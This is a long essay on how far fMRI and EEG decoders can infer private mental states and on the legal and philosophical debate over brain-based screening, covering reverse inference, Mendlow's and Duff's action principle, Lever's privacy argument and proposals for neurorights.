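# Limits on Inferring Private Mental States from Neural Measurements

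## What brain measurements are and how the privacy debate began

A neural measurement is any recording of the brain's structure or activity, such as a scan or an electrode signal. Neuroscientists use these recordings to infer mental states, such as what a person is looking at, whether she recognises a photograph, or whether she is anxious. Inferring a mental state from neural measurements alone is usually called brain reading. It becomes contentious when a court, border agency, employer or insurer wants to use it for brain-based screening, which means testing people to sort them for suspicion, work, custody or access. Lawyers, neuroscientists and philosophers have argued since the early 2000s over whether the law should allow such screening. A version of the argument now extends to AI models, because researchers can train small classifiers, called probes, to read properties from the numbers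 a model computes internally.

### From signal to pattern

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), one of the two instruments that come up most often, detects changes in blood oxygen. When nerve cells in a patch of brain become more active, they consume more oxygen, and the local vessels deliver more fresh blood than the cells need. The scanner detects the resulting drop in oxygen-depleted haemoglobin. Researchers call this the blood-oxygenation-level-dependent, or BOLD, signal. The output is a grid of small cubes called voxels, each with one number that is updated every second or every few seconds.

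A rising BOLD signal indicates rising activity only when blood flow increases more than oxygen use. In the classic measurements that *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* (2025) cites, stimulating the senses raised blood flow two to four times as much as it raised oxygen use. But the paper also reports that the signal and oxygen metabolism can move in opposite directions. *A tight relationship between BOLD fMRI activation/deactivation and increase/decrease* in single-neuron responses (2025) supports the conventional reading. It found that the BOLD signal and the firing of nearby neurons rose and fell together in a region of association cortex. The study covered only that region in two patients with epilepsy, so it cannot establish whether the same holds elsewhere in the brain. BOLD seems to be a fair guide to local activity most of the time.

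Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to measure voltage from the summed electrical activity of large numbers of cells. *Towards a Governance Framework for Brain Data* (Ienca, Fins and colleagues, 2021) therefore classes EEG as a direct measurement and fMRI as an indirect one. EEG tracks brain events to within milliseconds but shows only roughly where in the brain they happen. The response to a single stimulus is tiny compared with the background activity, so experimenters usually present a stimulus many times and average the recordings into a waveform called the event-related potential.

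Inferring a mental state from a voxel grid or a waveform requires filtering and condensing the raw signal into a pattern, then matching that pattern to a mental state. A decoder often does the matching.

### How a decoder learns

A decoder is a statistical model that maps neural measurements to a mental state or its content. *Decoding the Brain*, a paper on the limits of decoding, introduces the method with a hypothetical experiment. People in a scanner look at two striped patches, tilted in different directions, over repeated trials to test whether the two tilts evoke patterns of brain activity different enough to tell apart.

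In an invented example, one volunteer completes eight runs, and in each run she sees the left-tilted patch ten times and the right-tilted patch ten times. Every trial yields a list of voxel values, which the experimenter labels 1 if the patch tilted left or −1 if it tilted right. The experimenter then trains the decoder on seven of the runs, which contain 140 labelled trials. For the kind of linear decoder that *Decoding Multiple Sound Categories in the Human Temporal Cortex* describes, training means finding a weight for each voxel and one constant, so that the weighted sum of the voxel values plus the constant is positive for one label and negative for the other. With two voxels, weights of 1 and −1 and a constant of zero, a trial with signals of 0.8 and 0.3 scores 0.5, so the decoder outputs "left".

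The decoder is then tested on the eighth run, which was not used in training, and has to label its 20 trials from the voxel values alone. If it gets 15 right, its accuracy is 75 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The experimenter trains and tests the decoder eight times, holding out a different run each time, and averages the results. *Dynamics of fMRI patterns reflect sub-second activation sequences* used this eight-run scheme on real data. Holding trials back is essential because a model with thousands of voxels to weigh and 140 examples to learn from can fit the training trials perfectly by memorising their noise.

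The 75 per cent accuracy was measured on this volunteer, with this scanner and these two patches. If she shuts her eyes, the decoder will still return "left" or "right", since those are the only labels it has. *Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition* (2017) noted that studies of this kind typically achieve their accuracy by working in a very narrow context. It also noted that there was little evidence at the time that decoders carried over to new sites, new experimental designs or new groups of people, as they would have to for screening strangers.

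### Why an active region does not identify a state

In most experiments, the researcher brings about a mental state and observes what the brain does. Reverse inference starts with a pattern of brain activity and infers the mental state that may have produced it. The standard analysis is *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), in which the psychologist Russell Poldrack complained of an epidemic of this kind of argument. Researchers find that area Z was active in their study, note that in other studies it was active when people were engaged in process X, and conclude that the people in their own study were engaged in X.

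As logic this is a fallacy, the same one as concluding from a wet street that it has rained. It would be valid only if area Z were active in X and in nothing else, and brain regions are rarely so specialised. Poldrack did not throw the inference out, though. He treated it as evidence of a certain strength, which Bayes' theorem can measure. Write L for "language processing is going on" and A for "the area is active":

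P(L | A) = P(A | L) × P(L) ÷ [P(A | L) × P(L) + P(A | not L) × P(not L)]

To fill in the terms, he searched BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers, for activity in part of Broca's area, the textbook language region of the left frontal lobe. Activity appeared there in 166 of the 869 comparisons that involved language (19 per cent) and in 199 of the 2,353 that did not (about 8 per cent). Someone who began at even odds that a task involved language should therefore move to a probability of 0.69 after seeing activity there. The odds grow by a factor of 2.3, called the Bayes factor, and statisticians by convention call anything from 1 to 3 weak evidence.

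How probable the mental state was before the scan matters as much as the scan result. If that probability was one in ten, the same brain activity raises it only to about one in five. In screening, the starting probability is the base rate, the share of the tested group that really has the state.

These figures depend on the size of the region. When Poldrack shrank it to a 4-millimetre cube, the Bayes factor rose to 4.5, and with a 40-millimetre cube it fell to 1.7. He also thought that networks of regions might be more selective than single ones, and he warned that the database's categories were crude. A decoder that weighs many voxels at once can therefore do better than an inference from one active region, but it still makes a reverse inference. *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data* (2025) explains that a pattern that appears when people report anxiety shows that a new person is anxious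 only if the pattern is specific to anxiety. Poldrack added that behaviour has the same weakness. For example, a person may raise their voice because they are angry or because the telephone line is bad.

### Five things to infer and three ways to use them

"Mental state" can refer to a perception, a thought, recognition or an emotion, and success in inferring one kind is little evidence of success with another. The grating decoder recovers the content of a perception, and more ambitious decoders aim to recover the content of a thought. A recognition test has the narrower aim of detecting whether the brain responds to something, such as a picture of a murder weapon, as familiar. It cannot show how the person came to know the weapon, and a witness might respond just as the killer does. Detecting an emotion doesn't by itself identify its object, since a traveller may be afraid of anything from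 the flight to the customs officer.

Lasting traits are less directly linked to the brain signal. In *Neuroethics* (2005), the neuroscientist Martha Farah reviewed experiments by Turhan Canli and colleagues, who found that more extraverted people showed a stronger response in the amygdala, a structure involved in emotion, to pictures of puppies and ice cream and, in a later experiment, to happy faces. The correlation was moderately strong, so a scan could only narrow the range in which someone's extraversion probably fell. Future conduct is the least directly linked to the signal. To build a decoder for it, researchers would have to follow people for years and record what they do, and a person may still decide to act differently.

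People also use the results in different ways. Suppose someone has burned down a warehouse. Police show a suspect details that only the culprit should know and record his EEG. The measurement is evidence about a past act, and a court can check it against receipts and an alibi. If the suspect admits setting the fire but disputes that he meant to destroy the building, the measurement is instead evidence of his state of mind during the act. Intent has long mattered in criminal law, but a scan made months later records the brain on the day of the scan. In a third case, there has been no fire. A storage company scans job applicants, finds in one of them a pattern it associates with arson, and rejects him. The inferred state is the only reason for treating him differently, and there is no act he could deny or explain.

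### How the debate began

Farah (2004) recalled in *Neuroethics*, a short article for physicians, that few people used the word "neuroethics" in the late 1990s, and those who did meant consent and rationing in the treatment of neurological patients. William Safire, a newspaper columnist who chaired the Dana Foundation, gave the word its new sense. The foundation sponsored a conference in San Francisco in May 2002, hosted by Stanford University and the University of California, San Francisco. The proceedings are the Dana Foundation's *Neuroethics* (2002).

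Later that year, Farah (2002), in *Emerging ethical issues in neuroscience*, picked out three of the new field's ethical problems as both novel and near: brain reading, drugs that enhance healthy people, and treatment by court order. The attacks of September 11, 2001, had revived interest in screening people for their attitudes and allegiances, and Brain Fingerprinting Laboratories was already selling an EEG test for guilty knowledge. Farah thought the science was far short of mind reading, and most individual scans were ambiguous. But some fell clearly outside the normal range. One laboratory had told her that it could identify at least half of recently detoxified cocaine users by their amygdala response to drug-related pictures. A test can therefore reveal private information about a few people even if it fails on most, and the people being scanned need not know what the pictures are for.

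Her best-known formulation came in the 2005 review in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. For the first time, Farah wrote, technology might breach the privacy of the mind, so that others could judge someone "not only by their actions, but also by their thoughts and predilections". She presented this as a possibility without recommending it, and a few pages later she said that imaging could not yet accurately infer any of the traits she had listed. She also granted that brain measures are one causal step closer to mental states than questionnaires or polygraph traces, and so might one day outperform both. Her more immediate worry was that people would trust brain images too readily. Popular writers were claiming that "the brain does not lie", overlooking the signal processing, statistics and assumptions needed to turn brain activity into a coloured picture.

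### The New York City Bar report

Lawyers took up the subject in June 2005, when the New York City Bar Association's Committee on Science and Law published *Are Your Thoughts Your Own?*. The report examines "neuroprivacy", by which the committee meant the privacy of mental functioning as revealed by brain imaging and related tests. Much of it concerns reliability, and the committee asked who interprets a scan, which machine produced it, how many subjects were studied and what controls were used. The committee quoted the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who did not object to courts seeing scans of a stroke or a tumour but thought functional imaging from experiments was unfit for court, because its interpretation depends on each study's hypothesis and design.

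The committee discussed two court cases involving brain fingerprinting, which looks for the P300, a brainwave that a person reportedly emits on encountering information he already knows. In Iowa, a convicted murderer named Harrington sought a new trial. The test's developer, Lawrence Farwell, testified that Harrington's brain held no information about the killing but did hold information consistent with his alibi. The trial court accepted that the P300 effect was valid (the committee took this passage from the company's own website) but found the evidence unpersuasive. The Iowa Supreme Court granted a new trial in 2003 on other grounds. An Oklahoma court was also unpersuaded in 2005, finding no real evidence beyond Farwell's affidavit that the technique had been extensively tested or had a low error rate.

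The committee's discussion of confinement is more balanced than its title suggests. Some states could hold sex offenders in psychiatric hospitals after their prison terms, and almost never released them. Washington had conditionally released five of 121 in ten years. Better evidence about such an offender's mind might lead to his release or prolong his confinement, and refusing a scan might also prolong it. The US Supreme Court had allowed prisons to withdraw privileges from inmates who refused a treatment programme that included polygraph tests, and the committee saw no reason to expect gentler treatment for people who refused brain imaging. It imagined parents in custody disputes under similar pressure, though all these uses of brain imaging were still conjecture in 2005.

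The committee thought existing law offered only piecemeal protection, through statutes on lie detectors, medical records and research. Genetic privacy law looked like a partial model, because genes and brain scans may both allow predictions about a person that he cannot easily control, and employers had already misused genetic tests. But genetic information mostly predicts disease, while brain information might also predict behaviour and perhaps eventually show what someone is thinking at the moment. Brain information also leaves more room for bias in interpretation.

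The committee's conclusions depended on who wanted the information. It held that in hiring and insurance, privacy outweighs a company's financial interests and a person should have the chance "to be judged by his or her actions". Neither claim depends on the scanner being inaccurate. The committee set no such bar for civil commitment, criminal investigation or counter-terrorism, and left legislatures to weigh the state's power to protect the public against the individual's privacy.

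## The view that people should be judged by their actions, not their thoughts

The Roman jurist Ulpian wrote that no one suffers punishment for a thought (*cogitationis poenam nemo patitur*), and the line survives in the Digest, the sixth-century compilation of Roman law. Criminal lawyers still quote it, and hardly any of them dispute it. The New York City Bar committee had something broader in mind when it defended job applicants' chance to be judged by their actions, because an employer who turns an applicant away does not punish her. The broader idea is the action principle, the view that people should be judged by what they do, not by thoughts inferred about them. Put together from the reasons its defenders give, the argument runs:

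1. Many thoughts come unbidden, and nobody should pay a penalty for something she did not choose.
2. People never act on most of their bad thoughts, so a bad thought is usually harmless and a poor sign of what someone will do.
3. A person who has not yet acted can still change her mind, and others owe her the chance.
4. The state may not reach into someone's mind by force to remove a bad thought, and it may not use penalties to the same end.
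5. Therefore, those with power over people should judge them by what they do, not by thoughts inferred about them.

Lawyers used to argue more simply, as the eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone did, that no earthly court could punish a bare intention because none could "search the heart". Gabriel Mendlow, in *Why Is It Wrong To Punish Thought?* (2018), replies that courts can already establish intentions from a confession, a diary or an accomplice's testimony. An accurate decoder would weaken Blackstone's reason further. The principle therefore needs a justification that holds even when others know for certain what a person was thinking.

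### Unbidden thoughts and idle ones

A diarist who finds out that her family reads her diary can leave things out. Rainey, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Brain Recording, Mind-Reading, and Neurotechnology*, ask what the equivalent would be for someone who expects others to read her brain activity, since she can hardly avoid having revealing thoughts. Some ugly thoughts are also part of thinking well, because people consider options they despise to reject them and bad arguments to answer them. Penalizing such thoughts would punish people who could not help having them or who were doing nothing wrong.

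The first premise protects stray impulses, but not the worst thoughts, such as those of a man who spends a week deciding to kill his brother. Mendlow notes that people have voluntary control over at least some of their intentions, particularly those they form after deliberating.

The second premise has a similar gap. The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen warned that if the law punished every improper thought, "all mankind would be criminals". Mendlow finds this facile, because life would be just as unbearable if the law punished every unkind act. Lawmakers avoid this by punishing only the grave ones, and they could be equally selective about thoughts.

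Some kinds of thought may be dangerous enough to single out, while others are not. The legal philosopher Antony Duff distinguishes fantasies, which can be complete without any action, from intentions, which fail unless the person acts. Wanting an enemy dead is sometimes said to be common, but intending to kill him is rare and commits a person to watching for an opportunity and taking it. People also tend to stick with decisions they have invested in and to discount evidence against them. Mendlow concludes that a firm intention to kill, in a competent person with the means, could be at least as dangerous as reckless driving. He gives no figures for how often people carry out such intentions, so the comparison rests on reasoning about what intentions are for. It still seems right, and it means that "most thoughts are harmless" cannot justify a complete ban. That premise is a much stronger objection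 to the storage company's rejection of an applicant over a brain pattern it associated with arson, since a person could have the pattern without even wishing to burn anything.

### The chance to change one's mind

Duff's own defence rests on what others owe to someone who can still be reasoned with. Until a would-be offender begins the crime, others may argue with her, warn her and remind her of the penalty. If they use force instead, they treat her as a person whom reasons cannot reach, and they take away her *locus poenitentiae*, the opportunity to repent. The argument also explains why legislatures sometimes criminalise preparation, such as collecting materials for a bomb, but never a bare decision. A ban on preparation leaves her less time for second thoughts, but a ban on intention would leave her none, because the offence would be complete as soon as she decided.

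Mendlow thinks Duff has assumed what he needs to prove. If intending to kill is already a serious wrong, someone who intends to kill has already had her chance not to commit it. It is also not obvious that respect requires waiting. Douglas Husak, another theorist of criminal law, imagines a man whose friends have tried for years to talk him out of a violent plan. Expecting him to do what he has firmly decided to do is, in a way, taking him seriously as someone who governs his own conduct. Duff suggested to Mendlow that the state should hold back until a person has begun the "primary wrong", meaning the wrong he intends to commit. But an ordinary attempt is also wrong largely because of what it aims at, and almost everyone accepts punishment for attempts. Mendlow is left with a reason against punishing intentions that other reasons might outweigh.

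Duff's argument is stronger for most people whom an institution might screen, because they have formed no intention to do wrong. He says that coercing people because they are likely to do wrong is most obviously disrespectful when the prediction is based on some indicator of dangerousness other than an intention. Mendlow's objections do not apply to that case, because the person being screened has made no decision that others could take seriously.

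### Mendlow's argument from mind control

Mendlow, who teaches law and philosophy at the University of Michigan, wants to explain why punishing a thought wrongs the thinker even when the thought is dangerous, wicked and proven. He compares punishing thoughts to torture, which produces unreliable information but should be avoided for a more basic reason.

Mendlow begins with the link between punishment and force. Police who find a man illegally selling loose cigarettes can confiscate them as well as charge him, and they can forcibly remove a bomb-maker from his laboratory. Mendlow finds no type of crime that violates what he calls the Enforceability Constraint, which holds that the state may punish only what it may, in principle, forcibly prevent merely because it is wrong. He includes "in principle" because force may be impermissible in a particular case. If police could stop a man making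 methamphetamine in a tree house only by felling the tree and paralysing him, they must hold back. He has a right not to be paralysed but no right to make the drug, so the state may still punish him for making it.

Mendlow also derives the constraint from more general ideas about rights. Suppose the state would wrong a woman by forcibly stopping an act of hers merely because the act is wrong, and the injustice lies in the stopping itself rather than in some side injury. If the act is innocent, or at least less bad than any proper crime, punishing her is plainly unjust. If it is as bad as things the law does punish, the likely explanation for why the state may not stop it is that she has a right to do it. Force would violate that right, and Mendlow suggests that punishment would too, since it imposes terrible consequences on her merely because the act is wrong.

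The argument also relies on a right of mental integrity, meaning freedom from direct and forcible manipulation of one's mind. Police may question a man who intends a crime, reason with him, follow him and stand ready to stop him, but they may not drug him until the intention goes away. Mendlow thinks this would be wrong even with a device that reliably found malevolent intentions and removed them without other damage. So the state may never remove a thought merely because it is wicked. Since the state may punish only what it could in principle stop for that same reason, it may not punish thoughts.

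The right has exceptions. In *Washington v. Harper* (1990), the US Supreme Court let a prison forcibly medicate a mentally ill inmate who was dangerous, if the treatment was in his medical interest. Mendlow can accept this because the reason for intruding is public safety, not the wickedness of the inmate's thoughts. *Sell v. United States* (2003) is harder to reconcile with the right because it lets the state medicate some defendants simply to make them fit for trial. If that justifies altering a mind, one might ask why suppressing a murderous intention does not. Mendlow leaves open whether the doctrine is mistaken or whether the need to restore a deluded defendant is more pressing. He gives only a partial answer to why the mind deserves more protection than the body: a person's mental states determine who she is far more than her actions do.

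Mendlow's argument depends mostly on the step from force to punishment, which Brennan-Marquez (2019) attacks in *Brennan-Marquez on The Power to Punish*. He agrees that the two powers are linked, but says that the power to control implies the power to punish, not the other way round as Mendlow holds. If so, a ban on controlling thoughts leaves open whether the state may punish them. Wallace-Wolf (2021), in *Think Again*, doesn't rely on this link. He argues that people have a fundamental moral interest in thinking, and that thinking partly consists in believing and intending whatever one takes to be warranted, even when it isn't. He concludes that the law should protect odious intentions along with good ones. This explains more directly what a thinker loses when the state punishes her thoughts, but Wallace-Wolf still has to show why her interest outweighs the safety of the person she means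 to kill.

Even if Mendlow's argument succeeds, it is narrower than the action principle. His right protects people from having their minds altered, and scanning only measures them. His constraint applies to criminal punishment, and he accepts that in other areas of law the state may often sanction what it could not have stopped by force. An employer who rejects an applicant because of a scan neither alters her mind nor punishes her.

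### Equal citizens and the secret ballot

In *Neuroscience v. Privacy?* (2010), the political philosopher Annabelle Lever gives a reason for this view that can apply to employers and insurers. She starts from the secret ballot, which is usually justified as a protection against bribery and intimidation. John Stuart Mill opposed the secret ballot because he believed these dangers had faded by the 1860s. Lever thinks he overlooked how secrecy reflects a voter's standing. Citizens are entitled to vote whether or not others approve of their reasons, and they do not have to demonstrate any special virtue first. Legislators, by contrast, hold power over others, so they vote openly even though they may be easier to intimidate.

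She also objects to shaming people who vote selfishly or carelessly, which is the remedy supporters of open voting have in mind. Public shaming is usually out of proportion to the harm. It falls hardest on people who are unpopular, poor, shy or inarticulate, whatever they have done, and it isn't limited, as legal punishment is, by concern for fairness and rehabilitation.

Lever's argument supports an action principle, though she does not state one. If a citizen need not show that her motives are good to vote, it is hard to see why she should have to show it in a scanner to get a job or board an aeroplane. Shy and inarticulate people would also have the most trouble explaining away an incriminating result. But her argument has a limit that Mendlow's lacks. Because she ties privacy to the power a person holds, it protects a warehouse clerk better than a judge or a minister, and someone could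 use it to defend closer scrutiny of people in high office.

Lever doubts that neuroscience is the main threat to privacy. Employers could learn a good deal about women's plans for children by asking, if the law did not forbid the question. People's thoughts therefore stay private mostly because of law and custom, and less because they are hard to discover.

### What people choose to reveal

Rainey and colleagues ask whether, if mind-reading were possible, a person should be judged by what she reveals voluntarily or by what others can read from her thoughts. They do not settle the question, but most of what they say favours voluntary disclosure. When someone decides to act, she has already weighed and restrained her impulses, reasons and desires. A device that picked up an impulse before she had dealt with it might record something she went on to overrule, so it would not necessarily give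 a truer picture of her than her own account.

Rainey and colleagues' main example is a speech prosthesis, a device that turns the brain activity of imagined speech into audible words. An oversensitive device might voice parts of the user's inner monologue. One that used a language model to predict her next word might produce words she had never decided to say, and listeners would still attribute them to her. Rainey and colleagues want users to have veto control, the ability to stop or retract the output, so that there is a practical difference between what she says and what the device picks up. They say that current decoding is not exactly mind-reading. Yet people may stop thinking freely if they merely believe that others can read their thoughts, and an employer may misjudge an applicant by relying on a device that does not work.

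Judging people by their actions differs from judging them by what they voluntarily disclose. If a man tells a friend that he means to burn down a warehouse and then does nothing, Mendlow would still shield him from punishment for the intention. But the action principle does not protect the silence of a man who has burned down a warehouse and refuses to say why. Any objection to brain evidence against him must rest on how the police obtained it, which is a matter of mental privacy, the right against self-incrimination, or freedom of thought as treaties protect it.

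### Conduct as the better evidence

In the 2009 chapter *Actions Speak Louder than Images*, Stephen Morse, a law professor who has also worked as a forensic psychologist, argues that conduct is nearly always better evidence than a brain scan of whether a defendant meant to do harm and could reason about it. Criminal prohibitions address persons. "Brains do not commit crimes," he writes. "Acting people do." He accepts that courts must look into mental states, since responsibility depends on them.

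He sorts the cases by how clear the conduct is. If the conduct and the scan agree, the scan adds little or nothing. If they conflict, the court should rely on the conduct, much as a doctor should believe a patient who moves freely and feels no pain even though an MRI shows a damaged spine. If the conduct is ambiguous, a scan may decide the matter if it is scientifically valid and bears on the exact question before the court.

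Morse advised on a case in which a defendant said she was not intelligent enough to have formed the intent her offence required. Her IQ scores were in the mid-60s, and nobody could tell whether she was faking. He suggested checking whether she had ever taken a screening test for a job or met her children's teachers. The records showed that her intelligence was far above average. In another case, a 63-year-old businessman had strangled his wife and thrown her from a twelfth-floor window, and doctors then found a large benign cyst pressing on his frontal cortex. The cyst was consistent with a defect of reasoning, but nothing in his life before or after the killing suggested one, so Morse thought it did not excuse him. The cyst might have mattered if his history had been more troubled.

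By 2016 Morse was more sceptical. In an article that reused the chapter's title, he wrote that neuroscientific evidence is "scarcely helpful" in resolving the legal issue when the conduct is unclear. Under either version of his ranking, a court that always prefers clear conduct will sometimes believe a careful liar over an accurate scan, because she behaves like an innocent person. Scientific progress could also weaken Morse's position more easily than Mendlow's or Lever's, because his depends on how good the scans are.

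### Criminal intent, attempt and conspiracy

Critics of the principle can point out that criminal liability often depends on what a person was thinking. Morse cites the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's remark that even a dog can tell a kick from a stumble. If two men's feet move in the same way, and a court punishes the man who kicked but acquits the man who stumbled, it seems to punish the first man for his thoughts. Mendlow answers that a kick is one action, not a leg movement with a thought attached. The court punishes the whole action. Nobody supposes that part of the sentence is for moving a leg, and there is no more reason to suppose that part of it is for the intention.

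This works well when the thought guides the act. It fits less well with *Holloway v. United States* (1999), in which the Supreme Court interpreted a carjacking statute that requires intent to cause death or serious harm. The Court held that conditional intent was enough, so a carjacker who hoped to hurt nobody but would have used his gun if the driver had resisted met the requirement. The case comes close to punishing a plan, because he never acted on his readiness to kill, though one can argue that this readiness made the robbery itself graver.

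Attempted crimes raise the problem in another form. A later essay by Mendlow begins with Sophocles's Ajax, who creeps up on the Greek commanders' camp to torture and kill them. The goddess Athena clouds his mind, and he attacks the army's sheep instead. His belief about whom he is killing separates him from a man who merely kills sheep. Duff would answer that Ajax had gone beyond planning and embarked on the crime, had used up his chance to turn back, and failed only because Athena interfered.

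Sometimes, though, nobody can tell what an act is without knowing the thought behind it. The criminal lawyer Glanville Williams described a man who walks up to a haystack, fills his pipe and strikes a match. He may want to smoke or to burn the stack, and a believable confession would settle which. A reliable brain measurement could in theory do the same. That would be consistent with judging people by their actions, since the man has struck the match. The danger is in treating ever earlier and more ambiguous steps as crimes. Duff warned that if any first step towards an offence were enough, prosecutors would rely even more on confessions, which invites abuse. They might come to rely on scans in the same way.

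Conspiracy is the crime of agreeing to commit another crime. Defenders of this view can reply that making an agreement is an action, but that reply works only if there was a real agreement. In *United States v. Valle* (2015), the "Cannibal Cop" case, a federal appeals court had to consider the line between fantasy and real intent. If the parties were only sharing a fantasy, they agreed to nothing, and a conviction would punish them for what they imagined.

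### Heavier sentences for hate crimes

Many legal systems punish an assault more severely if the attacker chose his victim out of prejudice. Sullum (2012), in *Dharun Ravi's Thought Crimes*, makes the common complaint that such laws punish opinion. The usual reply is that the prejudice makes the assault worse, because beating a stranger for being gay also threatens other gay people, whereas the same beating over a parking space would not.

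Mendlow thinks lawyers dismiss the complaint too easily. In *Thoughts, Crimes, and Thought Crimes* (2020), he defends the rule that the proper target of punishment is always the criminal action, never the mental state treated as a separate wrong. He expects that rule to change how courts punish hate crimes, attempts and terrorism. *The Elusive Object of Punishment* (2019) suggests that the dispute is so hard to end because people may disagree about which wrong a statute is meant to punish, and the statute's wording often doesn't settle the question.

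Under Mendlow's rule, a judge could lengthen a sentence because prejudice made the attack more serious, but not to punish the prejudice itself. Evidence of the attacker's motive at the time would be relevant, but a brain scan showing general hostility towards a group would not.

### Detention for dangerousness

Preventive detention, such as the confinement of sex offenders after their prison terms, is the strongest challenge to the principle. Mendlow replies that American laws of this kind require proof of earlier violence, and that no American jurisdiction detains people for a proclivity alone. California's law requires a conviction for a qualifying offence, a diagnosed mental disorder and a likelihood of further violence.

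The reply is true but incomplete. The man has already served his sentence for what he did, and he is still confined because of a judgement about what he is like and what he will do. His past conduct makes him eligible for detention but does not fully justify it.

Mendlow concedes that nothing in principle bars the state from detaining people on the basis of their thoughts alone, if that were necessary to protect the public and nothing less intrusive would work. He doubts that the state could ever show this. His defence of the action principle is therefore categorical against punishment, but against preventive detention it depends on evidence, and his answer could change if predictions of reoffending from brain scans improved. Duff objects to coercing people on the basis of a forecast of what they will do, so better predictions would weaken his argument less. Lever accepts that there may be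 good reasons to supervise released sex offenders more closely than others. But she argues that officials may not assume these offenders' interest in privacy is merely selfish or deceitful, because that would treat them as incapable of governing themselves.

### Blame for attitudes

People often blame one another for thoughts. Mendlow imagines learning that an acquaintance believes him to be miserly and dishonest because of his ethnicity. He would resent it and expect an apology, and he would be no more willing to forgive the man if told that the prejudice was ingrained and involuntary. The philosopher Robert Adams defended this kind of reaction in "Involuntary Sins" (1985). According to Mendlow, Adams held that people are morally but not legally accountable for involuntary bad states of mind.

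If Adams is right, the first premise is false as a general claim about morality, because people can be at fault for thoughts they did not choose. Defenders of the principle can still argue that institutions should not judge thoughts because of the power they hold. A court can imprison someone and an employer can take away a livelihood, while a friend who resents a prejudice can say so, hear an explanation and forgive. This narrower argument seems sound and fits Adams's distinction between moral and legal accountability, but it restricts only institutions and leaves friends and neighbours free to judge.

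Brain measurements add a further difficulty, because a neural response is not itself an attitude. Morse describes research in which people's brain activity differed depending on whether they saw a face of their own race or another. He then imagines a woman who shows this difference but has never expressed a racist view and has always treated people fairly. Adams gives a reason to blame her if she feels contempt, but the scan does not show that she does, and Morse doubts that the scan should matter legally at all.

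### What the principle forbids and what it leaves open

In the warehouse case, the action principle does not forbid using the suspect's EEG as evidence that he set the fire, because the court would be judging him for an act. Under Morse's ranking, a credible alibi would still outweigh the EEG.

The principle also allows a court to consider brain evidence of whether a person who set fire to a building meant to destroy it, because intent is part of the act. The court may use that evidence to decide which crime the person committed, but not to lengthen the sentence for malice that played no part in the fire.

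The principle protects people like the storage company's rejected applicant, who has done nothing. One objection to rejecting him is that such a pattern is a poor sign of what he will do. Better scanners would weaken that objection, but they would not answer Duff's point that he can still decide how to act, or Lever's that he should not have to prove to strangers that his thoughts are good.

It is less clear whether this view rules out screening that leads only to further inquiry. A border officer might scan every traveller and take some of them aside for ten minutes of questions. Mendlow allows the police to question and follow a man who intends a crime, so his argument gives these travellers little basis for objecting. Lever's argument gives them more, because they have done nothing to attract suspicion and the delay and embarrassment would fall most heavily on those least able to talk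 their way out of it.

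## Whether the brain needs privacy rules of its own

The action principle limits what people may do with a thought they have inferred. It does not stop a company from recording someone's brain or selling the recording. Since 2017, a group of scholars and campaigners has wanted the law to apply at that earlier stage, through rights that protect the brain or the mind as such. Their critics think a brain signal deserves no more protection than any other data that would support the same conclusion about a person.

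### The case for new rights

The ethicist Marcello Ienca and the lawyer Roberto Andorno proposed four rights in *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* (2017). Cognitive liberty is the freedom to use or refuse neurotechnology. Mental privacy protects people from having their brain data collected or decoded without consent. Mental integrity protects them from harmful tampering with the brain, such as hacking an implant. Psychological continuity protects their sense of remaining the same person, which brain stimulation might disturb. Screening only measures the brain, so it mostly affects cognitive liberty and mental privacy.

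Rafael Yuste, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, turned the idea into a political campaign. He co-founded the Neurorights Foundation, which lists five rights: mental privacy, personal identity, free will, fair access to mental augmentation, and protection from bias. Its right to mental privacy would keep data from neural measurements private, let people have their data deleted, and strictly regulate its sale. According to the foundation's timeline, Chile's president signed a constitutional amendment protecting brain activity and brain data in October 2021.

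Nita Farahany, a professor of law and philosophy at Duke University, prefers one broad right, cognitive liberty, which she describes in *The Battle for Your Brain* (2023) as self-determination over one's brain and mental experiences. She would secure it largely by updating how courts interpret the existing rights to privacy, freedom of thought and self-determination.

All these proposals stem from a worry that people can't control what their brains reveal. People have always guessed at each other's mental states, and *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data* points out that hiding one's own is as much a social skill as reading other people's. Children learn to keep a straight face, but nobody learns to disguise the blood flow in their brain. Earlier methods also relied on something the person had said, done or shown, even if it was only sweat under a polygraph sensor. A good enough decoder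 could in principle detect a thought the person had never expressed in any way, which would be a new kind of inference if it ever worked outside the laboratory.

In 2026, the UK's data protection regulator commissioned a citizens' jury of 20 people to discuss neurotechnology. According to Mondaq's *Neurodata On The Regulatory Radar*, the jurors strongly agreed that brain data differs fundamentally from other personal data, because people cannot fully control what it captures, and they wanted a separate legal category for it.

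Some devices also act on the brain they measure, which a diary or a camera cannot do. An implant might detect a state and stimulate the brain to change it before the patient notices anything.

### The reply that only the inference matters

In *Brain Reading and Mental Privacy* (2011), Valtteri Arstila and Frank Scott doubted that brain reading threatens privacy in a way that other means of learning about minds do not. Jesper Ryberg strengthened this doubt in *Neuroscience, Mind Reading and Mental Privacy* (2017). People routinely read each other's moods and intentions from faces and voices without asking permission, and hardly anyone regards this as a violation of rights. If a right to mental privacy forbids learning someone's mental states without consent, it forbids this everyday practice too. If it forbids only the use of neurotechnology, its defenders have to explain why the method matters.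 Greater accuracy doesn't explain it, since an old friend may judge someone's mood better than any scanner.

*Governing Mental-State Inference* (Horiuchi, 2026) describes a hypothetical employer who receives a score classifying a job applicant as emotionally unstable. In one version, software computes the score from a wearable brain sensor, and in the other it uses the applicant's writing and old online posts. The accuracy, the employer and the decision are the same in both. A law about neural data may protect the applicant only in the first version, though she loses the same job for the same reason in each. Such a law would give employers a reason to buy the text software instead.

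In *Brain Data in Context* (2023), Daniel Susser and Laura Cabrera compare neurotechnology with gene sequencing and online surveillance, and conclude that its privacy problems are, at least for now, no different. They recommend the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity, which holds that information flows properly when it follows the norms of the setting it came from. Under it, a neurologist may share a patient's EEG with a colleague who is treating her but not with her employer, and the same rule applies to her blood test. Susser and Cabrera also fear that dwelling on what is special about the brain will weaken the wider effort for strong privacy law.

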